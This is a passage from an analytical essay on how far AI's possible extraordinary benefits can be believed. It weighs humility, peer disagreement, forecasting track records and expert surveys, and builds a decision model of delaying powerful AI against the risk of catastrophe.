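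This argument is much better because it compares the available options. If standing still is impossible, the dangers of going ahead don't settle the matter. But the argument depends on several predictions about China, diplomacy and the benefits of AI that a true agnostic couldn't make. The prediction about diplomacy was probably too pessimistic, at least about whether countries would talk. Bengio notes that some 30 countries took part in an AI safety summit in Britain later in 2023 and agreed on the need to control the risks, though they were a long way from agreeing to slow down.

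The defence also doesn't apply to most of AI governance. Even if nobody can stop AI, governments still have to decide whether to require audits, incident reports or security checks. Cowen partly accepts this, since he supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

Cowen is stricter about government power. The summary he posted with *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) describes him as arguing that people who fear extinction need a more convincing case and are too ready to reduce freedom because of a risk that is far from certain. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people, which is a respectable political principle. Bengio instead puts it on whoever wants to build the technology, and epistemic humility gives no reason to prefer either position.

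Cowen has since grown more confident about where AI is going. When a friend asked in 2026 what could stop or significantly slow it, Cowen answered "Not much" and saw a clear path to further progress. He has also asked people who worry about AI risk for predictions that someone could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that most of the investment advice he had received from such people was optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off. Investments can test predictions about AI's progress, but they are a poor test of beliefs about extinction because no one would be alive to collect the returns.

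### What humility asks of a person

So far "humility" has meant little more than admitting ignorance. In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) argue that it is a character trait, which a person has when they pay proper attention to their intellectual limitations and own them. To own a limitation is to admit it when appropriate, care about its effects and do something about it where possible. In one of their examples, an associate dean knows he is terrible at budgets but doesn't own this limitation. He overspends drastically and then blames his staff or the recession.

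They argue that humility takes more than judging your own beliefs accurately. A man might know that his opinions on current affairs are unjustified and still hold forth about them and turn hostile when questioned. They also deny that a humble person has to underrate their strengths. Humility lies between arrogance, where a person overlooks their limits, and servility, where they notice little else.

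On this account, humility is about how you treat your own limitations, so it doesn't require any particular opinion about AI. An official who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will be extraordinarily beneficial can be humble if she explains why and says what would change her mind. Someone who picked up a belief in AI cures at a conference and gets annoyed when a doctor asks about clinical trials isn't humble, whatever their credence. An official who disregarded everything she knew about drug development because "nobody can know" would be closer to servility.

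### When equally informed people disagree

Humility might still move her credence if she learned that other capable people disagreed with her. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher David Christensen describes friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks you should become much less confident in $43 and give the two answers roughly equal credence until somebody checks. Adam Elga defended a similar "equal weight view" in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). On this view, roughly, if you expected beforehand that you and an adviser were equally likely to be right in a disagreement, you shouldn't favour yourself once you disagree.

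This could support more than bare possibility. If the health official, whose estimate is 5%, met equally informed colleagues whose estimates were all 40%, the equal weight view would raise her estimate well above 5%. But it would also lower theirs, so it can't support optimism in general.

It's also unclear which figures they should average when they defer to each other. The two colleagues discussed earlier both arrived at about 5%, one because people would probably lose control of powerful AI and the other because it would probably never arrive. Averaging their final figures would leave them both at about 5%. If they instead averaged their answers to each question, they would give powerful AI a 50.5% chance of arriving and people a 50.5% chance of controlling it. Both were already 90% sure that the gains would be extraordinary if those things happened, so multiplying the three figures would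 put each colleague at about 23%, more than four times their original estimate.

Critics of the equal weight view also think it gives too little importance to the evidence. Thomas Kelly, for example, argued that if one person has reasoned well from the evidence and the other badly, they shouldn't have to give both opinions equal weight just because they looked equally reliable in advance. Critics further object that the view seems to undermine itself. Many able philosophers reject it, so by its own standard its supporters should become less sure of it.

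Elga himself thought that the view has less effect on messy disagreements than you might expect. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither has to regard the other as equally reliable on the subject. Disputes about AI are often similar. Alexander reports in *My AI Opinions* that most alignment specialists are more pessimistic than he is, while most ordinary people and ordinary AI experts are less pessimistic, and that he gives the two sides about equal weight as evidence. This is a reasonable way to handle his own ignorance, but he had to decide whose opinions to count, and someone who trusted the specialists more would get a different answer.

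### Credences without a single number

Perhaps the humble response is not to give an exact probability. Some philosophers think that when evidence is thin or hard to interpret, we should have an imprecise credence, often represented as a range. Elga gives the example of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems slightly absurd to give an exact probability that the next item will be toothpaste.

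A range can still be useful. On the earlier figures, preparing the drug regulator for a rush of new medicines is worthwhile at any credence above 1%. If the official's range runs from 2% to 20%, preparing is worthwhile throughout it. If it runs from 0.1% to 20%, preparing is worthwhile at some credences in the range but not at others, and she needs another rule for deciding.

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Elga argues that there is no good rule for acting on a range of probabilities. Suppose your credence that AI will be extraordinarily beneficial runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you a bet that loses £10 if it is and wins £15 if it isn't, then immediately offers you another that wins £15 if it is and loses £10 if it isn't. Each bet has an expected loss at some probabilities in your range, so it seems that you could reasonably refuse both. But taking both would have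 made you £5 richer whatever happened. Defenders of ranges have proposed rules for evaluating the two choices together, and philosophers still disagree about whether these work.

The case for the benefit requirement doesn't depend much on who wins this debate. Someone who puts the probability of extraordinary benefits anywhere from 1% to 60% hasn't ruled them out, but doesn't expect them either. If humility calls for wide ranges, it counts against requiring people to expect extraordinary benefits.

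### Cluelessness about consequences

We also face a deeper kind of ignorance, about whether our actions will do more good than harm. In Greaves's example, you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of you and then other people by a few seconds, which eventually changes which children they conceive, and those children affect the world for centuries. Greaves argues that these effects don't cancel out. If each effect is like a random step forwards or backwards, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps.

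Greaves thinks you should help her anyway. You have no more reason to expect a future tyrant from helping than from walking past, so the two possibilities get equal credence and cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and she finds the principle of indifference reasonable in such cases. This reasoning isn't available in cases of complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between the two kinds fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

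Decisions about AI look complex. Suppose a government is considering paying for a large public computing centre. The centre might lead to cures sooner, but it might also speed up a race that leaves less time for safety work. There are specific reasons on both sides, so we can't assume they cancel out. Believing that AI could be extraordinarily beneficial wouldn't settle whether the government should build the centre.

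In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, Cowen (2006) argued that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue even when our estimates of the long run are wildly uncertain, and that even a slight idea of the major consequences weakens the case for paralysis. This argument helps explain his later advice on AI, and it is a good reason to fund a promising cancer drug. But a slight idea that AI might kill everyone is also a slight idea of a major consequence, so the principle doesn't justify counting the cures AI might bring while ignoring that danger.

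### Scepticism that allows for being wrong

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives a good example of what a humble doubter might believe. He describes a "superintelligence perspective", on which AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, quickly become far more capable than any human and transform the world shortly afterwards. He leans towards what he calls responsible scepticism about this view. A responsible sceptic doesn't dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete or assume human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. Williams cites the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came the same week, as part of the progress a sceptic must take into account.

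Williams starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he admits that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive, so sceptics have to accept that the other side might be right. He says this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt only on how fast and how far AI will go, not on its direction.

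Williams's sceptic neither rules out a century of progress in a decade nor expects it, and someone could work on AI governance while holding that view. Williams goes beyond the claim that such progress is possible by looking at what AI systems have done and how well people have predicted it, evidence that the humility argument doesn't use.

In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) suggests how policymakers can act before such questions are settled. He asks them to say openly when a policy rests on an assumption, consider what would follow if the assumption were wrong, and ask whose interests it serves. For instance, if a plan depends on AI improving steadily, they should work out what they would lose if progress flattened. He accepts that they will still need some assumptions to make policy for a new technology.

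One assumption he found throughout government AI strategies was that AI has unlimited potential to do anything that normally takes human intelligence. He was right to call this an assumption, but he answered it with another, that the technologies people call AI are "inherently limited" and have managed only narrow imitations of human intelligence. He hedged by saying that AI *could* remain ineffectual for certain applications for many years, but his general picture was out of date by 2026, and a ministry that had based its plans on it in 2023 would have needed new ones.

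His advice therefore applies to his own view as much as to the one he criticised. The health official could begin her plan for the drug regulator with a sentence such as "This plan assumes that AI may greatly increase the number of new medicines by 2045; if it doesn't, we will have wasted £10 million."

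## What do forecasts and their track record allow anyone to believe?

The health official's 5% is a forecast, and many other people have made similar ones. Researchers have spent several years collecting predictions about how well or badly AI will turn out, and they can now check enough of the short-range ones to see where people tend to go wrong.

### How to score a probability

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, you count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the forecast, and square the difference. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

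In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and world events. One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%, so their scores are:

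- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.977² ≈ 0.95
- experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.914² ≈ 0.84

Both scores are terrible, but a single terrible score doesn't prove much, since something with a 2.3% chance happens about once in every 43 tries. A forecaster's average over many questions is much more informative, and forecasters can expect better scores if they report what they believe. If you think something has a 30% chance and say 30%, your score will be 0.21 on average. If you say 0% to sound decisive, it will average 0.30, which is worse.

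Nobody can average forecasters' scores over many futures of AI, because only one will happen. Suppose the official says 5%, a colleague says 40%, and by 2045 the extraordinary benefits haven't arrived. Her squared error is 0.0025 and his is 0.16. But even if his 40% was exactly right, there was a 60% chance that the benefits wouldn't arrive, so the result is only weak evidence that her figure was better. It also comes twenty years too late to help her decide whether to prepare the drug regulator.

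Researchers have tried two ways of handling questions that won't resolve for decades. One is reciprocal scoring, which the Forecasting Research Institute used in the tournament. People earn credit for predicting what other forecasters will say, which gives them a reason to think carefully, but the whole group can still be wrong. The other is to see who does well on short-range questions and trust their long-range answers. When 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on them and their views about long-term risks, with optimists and pessimists doing about equally well.

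### What people have predicted

According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, the tournament's median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The institute defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This definition excludes a loss of human control that kills nobody and includes disasters from which people could recover. The figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, but the two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, although the institute set up the tournament partly to see whether they could persuade each other.

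The institute later picked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and had them work through the question together. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

The tournament was mostly about disasters, so it provides little evidence about benefits. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered both. AI Impacts, a research group, asked people who had published at leading AI conferences to suppose that machines could do every task better than people. Respondents then judged how good or bad this would eventually be for humanity by dividing 100% probability among five answers. For "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", the median among 2,704 responses was 10% and the mean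 was 23%. For "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", the median was 5% and the mean was 9%.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. Many respondents also took both extremes seriously. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

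These answers are less reliable than their precision makes them look. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists the usual problems with expert surveys: the wording changes the answers, the people who reply may be unusual, and any number they have just seen can pull their estimates towards it. Wording made a large difference in the 2023 survey. Researchers' combined estimate gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for even odds was 2116 when the question was whether machines could fully take over every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so it's hard to see what could justify a gap of 69 years.

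The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to do better with a standing panel, which lets it track how the same people's views change. It includes AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In two surveys between May and July 2026, the institute asked about the worst and best outcomes AI might bring. Panellists answered some questions twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, with AI still only a capable assistant, and once assuming rapid progress, with AI able to match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical work. The expert medians below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

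| Median expert forecast | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (about 2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (now 79) | 85 | 95 |
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts expect rapid progress to bring much larger benefits and much larger dangers, so someone who becomes convinced that AI will improve quickly has reason to raise their estimates of both.

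These gains would be wonderful, but they fall well short of what Amodei predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects medicine to defeat nearly all natural infectious disease, and lifespans to double, within a decade of powerful AI. The median expert, told to assume rapid progress, expects half a million deaths from three infectious diseases twenty years later and a life expectancy of 95 at the end of the century. Many panellists doubted that the problem was a lack of new treatments. They blamed poverty and weak health systems for most of the deaths, though some thought AI could reduce poverty too.

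Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries was growth of 20% a year. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects developing economies to grow by about 6% in 2050, close to their growth rate in the 2000s, and gives a one-in-ten chance of 11% or more. For rich countries, the median expert expects 5% and gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Forecasters don't seem to expect any of this to make people much happier. On a ladder from 0 to 10, people around the world rated their lives at 5.44 on average in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI improves.

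The public considered a smaller disaster less likely than the experts did. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

The panel's 23% figure for rapid progress is the experts' guess at what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. It at first seemed to be the probability of rapid progress, but readers on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed the difference, as the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) show, and the institute corrected its report. A person might be 90% sure that rapid progress won't happen and still guess that a fifth of the panel will say it did. Multiplying the 23% by the forecasts in the table therefore wouldn't give an overall estimate of AI's benefits.

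### Forecasts of economic growth

Growth forecasts are more modest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. An extra half percentage point of growth a year would leave the economy about 10% larger after twenty years, which is a large gain but not one on the scale of an industrial revolution.

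Growth forecasts are higher when people assume rapid AI progress. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that under this assumption, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.3% by 2030 and 3.5% by 2050, while the median AI expert expected 3.7% and 5.3%. For comparison, the American economy grew by about 4% a year during the boom after the Second World War. The economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 but barely raised their overall growth forecast, mainly because they think new technology takes a long time to spread.

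The economists may be more sober, but the history they rely on includes no economy in which machines can do nearly all mental work. The AI experts' weakness is that they know far more about AI than about why hospitals and building firms are slow to change.

### A record of expecting too little from AI

People have been bad at predicting what AI would be able to do, and have mostly underestimated it. The 2022 tournament included questions about how AI would perform at the Olympiad and on three other tests, one each in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6% across the four questions, and superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars doesn't seem to have carried over to AI.

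But the same forecasters expected too much of green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. So they didn't underestimate technology in general. AI test scores can jump as soon as a company trains a better model, whereas cheap hydrogen needs factories, customers and power lines. Most of AI's promised benefits to people also need things like these.

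Later forecasts of AI were also too low, according to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel had predicted less, but AI scored 94% by September. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Company leaders' predictions were better than their reputation suggests. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast quite well.

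Forecasters were most wrong about original mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, whose median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem until about 2054. A year later, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a breakthrough like this by the end of 2027. He notes that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Williams cites an AI-assisted proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

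Todd's evidence is strong, but it contains fewer independent surprises than it appears to. A forecaster who misjudges how fast AI is improving will be wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue together, so a dozen misses may come from one mistake. Todd thinks his own mistake was giving too little weight to a faster trend that began in 2024. Forecasters have also started to adjust. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

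Forecasters can also be too early. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario's predictions for 2025 were very accurate by the standards of the field.

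The group's forecasts have changed a lot since then. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed things down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

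Their main reason was an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

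The forecasters deserve credit for publishing this. It also shows how much a careful forecast can depend on one new piece of evidence. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so the next estimate could push the forecast back again. The update is still a good reason to take the arrival of very powerful AI in the next few years seriously. But it doesn't forecast benefits, and the forecasters themselves think that AI companies aren't ready to control such systems and want the whole industry to pause.

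### What AI has done for people so far

Forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities but have been roughly right about its economic effects so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the capability underestimates that forecasts of AI's benefits are also too low.

AI's achievements come closest to the large promises in mathematics. Todd reports that by October it had solved hundreds of important open problems besides the Millennium one. This is strong evidence for one of Amodei's assumptions, that AI can make discoveries that the best people in a field have failed to make. But checking a proof doesn't require recruiting patients or waiting for cells to grow, so we can't infer from the proofs whether a tenfold speed-up of biology is realistic. Most of the proofs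 also haven't yet made anyone healthier or richer.

In medicine, one of the best pieces of evidence is a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*, found that radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though this could have been chance. This is an excellent result for the women concerned, and expecting ordinary benefits like it doesn't require a grand theory. Amodei's figure was a 95% cut in cancer deaths, which the trial didn't measure.

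Three randomised trials of AI tutors had mixed results. Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone…*, reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its own AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that a learning programme in 18 Tennessee middle schools produced similarly small gains with or without an AI tutor, because students hardly ever used the tutor. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring…*, found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations. A good AI tutor can clearly help, but whether it does depends on the teachers and students, so a more capable model won't necessarily produce better results.

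If AI were already transforming work, the effect might show up in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but Axios attributed the government's upward revision of that figure partly to investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not anyone later benefits from the computers.

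None of this is strong evidence against extraordinary future benefits, because the people who expect them didn't expect them by 2026. Suppose someone gives the benefits a 30% chance, and thinks an unremarkable productivity figure this year was 80% likely if the benefits are coming and 95% likely if they aren't. Seeing that figure should lower their estimate only to about 27%. If productivity were still unremarkable ten years after AI could do nearly all office work, that would be much stronger evidence against the benefits.

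### How wide the range is

The official got 5% by multiplying three estimates: 50% that powerful AI arrives, 50% that people keep control of it, and 20% that the gains are then extraordinary. The track record of capability forecasts is mostly evidence about the first estimate, which now looks too low. If she raised it to 90%, her answer would rise to 9%. Even if she were certain that powerful AI was coming, her answer would be only 10%, because the other two estimates multiply to 10%.

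Those are also the numbers that forecasters know least about. On catastrophe, the estimates of 20% and 0.12% are far apart, and Irving's estimate of the chance that everyone dies is far above both. On the size of the gains, the panel's medians are much lower than Amodei's predictions, but its experts see a one-in-ten chance of growth that would double a rich country's economy about every seven years. A doubter might choose 70%, 40% and 5%, which multiply to 1.4%, while an enthusiast might choose 95%, 90% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%. It's hard to find anything in the forecasts or their record that shows either person is unreasonable.

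Estimates far outside that range are much harder to defend. To be 95% sure of extraordinary benefits, someone would have to be more than 98% sure of each of the three steps on average, even though many of the people building these systems say they don't know how to control them. Someone who gives powerful AI a 70% chance of arriving but puts the overall chance of extraordinary benefits at 0.1% would have to give the other two steps less than 4% each on average. Each of those low estimates would need its own good argument. Low estimates in this field have also been wrong before, as when forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold and it then reached that level.

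The evidence is good reason not to rule the benefits out, but people don't have to expect them. At least half the AI researchers who answered the 2023 question gave an extremely good outcome a chance of 10% or less, even assuming that machines could outperform people at everything. If AI governance were open only to people who thought such an outcome more likely than not, most of those researchers would be excluded.

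## When does the size of the possible benefit change the right policy?

The doubter who puts the chance of extraordinary benefits at 1.4% and the enthusiast who puts it at 60% might still vote for the same law. They seem most likely to disagree about whether to delay powerful AI to make it safer. A simple model shows when their beliefs about the benefits would change the answer.

### A model of delay

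Suppose a government can let the development of powerful AI go ahead now, or delay it while researchers work on safety. Five quantities matter:

- B is the expected benefit of AI if no catastrophe happens. It is an average over the wonderful and the ordinary outcomes, so it is higher for someone who thinks the wonderful ones are likelier.
- L is the further loss in a catastrophe, on top of missing out on B. It includes people's lives and everything they already have.
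- q is the probability of a catastrophe if AI goes ahead now.
- r is the lower probability of a catastrophe after the delay.
- c is the share of B that the delay costs.

The expected values are:

- going ahead: (1 − q)B − qL
- delaying: (1 − r)(1 − c)B − rL

Subtracting one from the other, delay is better when

(q − r)(B + L) > c(1 − r)B

The left side is the reduction in risk multiplied by everything a catastrophe would take away, including B. The right side is the benefit people give up by waiting, counted only in futures where they survive.

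Suppose the delay halves the risk, from 10% to 5%. If it loses 2% of the benefits, delay is better when 0.05(B + L) is more than 0.019B. This is true whatever B is, because 0.05B alone is more than 0.019B. If the delay loses 10% of the benefits, the right side rises to 0.095B, and delay is better only if B is less than about 1.1 times L.

A larger possible benefit increases both the loss from delay and the loss from a catastrophe, so it doesn't always strengthen the case for hurrying. In this example, each extra pound of benefit adds 5p to the case for delay. It adds 1.9p to the case against if delay loses 2% of the benefit, and 9.5p if it loses 10%. The two effects balance when c equals (q − r)/(1 − r), which here is about 5.3%. If c is higher, a large enough benefit justifies going ahead now, but if c is lower, no benefit does.

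When c is 10%, a fairly modest difference in credence can reverse the decision. Suppose extraordinary benefits would be worth ten times L and ordinary ones half of L. The health official thought there was a 20% chance of extraordinary gains if AI arrived and people kept control of it, so her B is 2.4L and she should go ahead. The doubter put that chance at 5%, which makes his B about 0.98L, so he should wait. The right decision changes at about 6.4%. The right policy here depends on a belief about benefits, but the official doesn't need to think extraordinary gains are likely.

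A delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk. If safety researchers would learn nothing in the extra time, r equals q and any delay that sacrifices benefits is a mistake. If a more careless developer would take the lead, r could even be higher than q. Many arguments about pausing AI, including Cowen's about China, are mainly about r.

Suppose the paperwork for the incident-reporting law the official is considering reduces AI's benefits by 0.01%, and the reports lower the risk from 10% to 9.9% because governments hear about near misses sooner. The balancing value of c is then about 0.11%, eleven times the actual reduction, so the law is worth having however large or small B is. If nobody read the reports, the law would reduce the benefits without lowering the risk. The official can therefore decide on the law without knowing whether AI will cure cancer, but should find out who will read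 the reports.

### How much is a richer world worth?

B is difficult to measure partly because getting twice as rich doesn't make people twice as well off. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studied how much this matters. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society can stop at any point and keep what it has gained. Jones says he made up the risk figures for illustration.

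He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it's worth starting. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more, so they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption from the beginning, which is more than the gain, so they should never start.

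When society should stop using AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Society should then use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however much people consume. Society should then stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk of extinction.

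Jones's second model allows for longer lives as well as higher consumption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Adopting AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| What AI brings | Gamma = 1.01 | Gamma = 2 | Gamma = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
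| Infinite consumption immediately | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If gamma is 2, replacing very fast growth with infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, raises it by 24 points. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", so the value of the extra years doesn't shrink as consumption rises. The kind of benefit can therefore matter much more than its size. On these figures, someone who expects AI to make everyone extremely rich without extending their lives should be almost as cautious as someone who expects 10% growth.

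Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and gamma at 2, Jones finds that it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, because more is at stake. If AI does extend lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because many future generations would live longer too.

A 91% chance of extinction is very hard to accept, and one of Jones's assumptions helps explain the result. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people see these as different and that this could justify more caution. He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk falls. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the analysis. A correction in August 2025 fixed a coding error and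 showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Whose benefits does a delay cost?

The largest benefits that anyone has seriously proposed led to an argument for patience, even though they seem to be an overwhelming reason for speed. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live if civilisation spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If the supercluster has about ten trillion stars and ten billion people could live around each, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

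Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny share of the total benefit, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the delay model, B is astronomically large but c is almost zero, so delay is easily the better policy if it reduces the risk by any meaningful amount.

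This argument counts people who might never exist as much as people who are alive, which many readers will reject. Another problem, which the philosopher David Thorstad raises in *High risk, low reward*, is that surviving this century doesn't gain very much if humanity faces high risks in every century. For example, if the risk is 20% a century forever, humanity would survive four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. Bostrom's enormous figures require the risk to be high now, then fall to a very low level and stay there, and Thorstad thinks there is little evidence that it will. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he adds that estimates like these often ignore other dangers and how populations change.

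Bostrom has since suggested that AI itself could greatly reduce the other dangers. If he is right, the risk might fall in the way his earlier argument requires. Oddly, great optimism about AI would then be a reason to take more time to build it.

Bostrom's later work leans towards faster AI development. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people who are already alive, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. Waiting isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

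He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching increases average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

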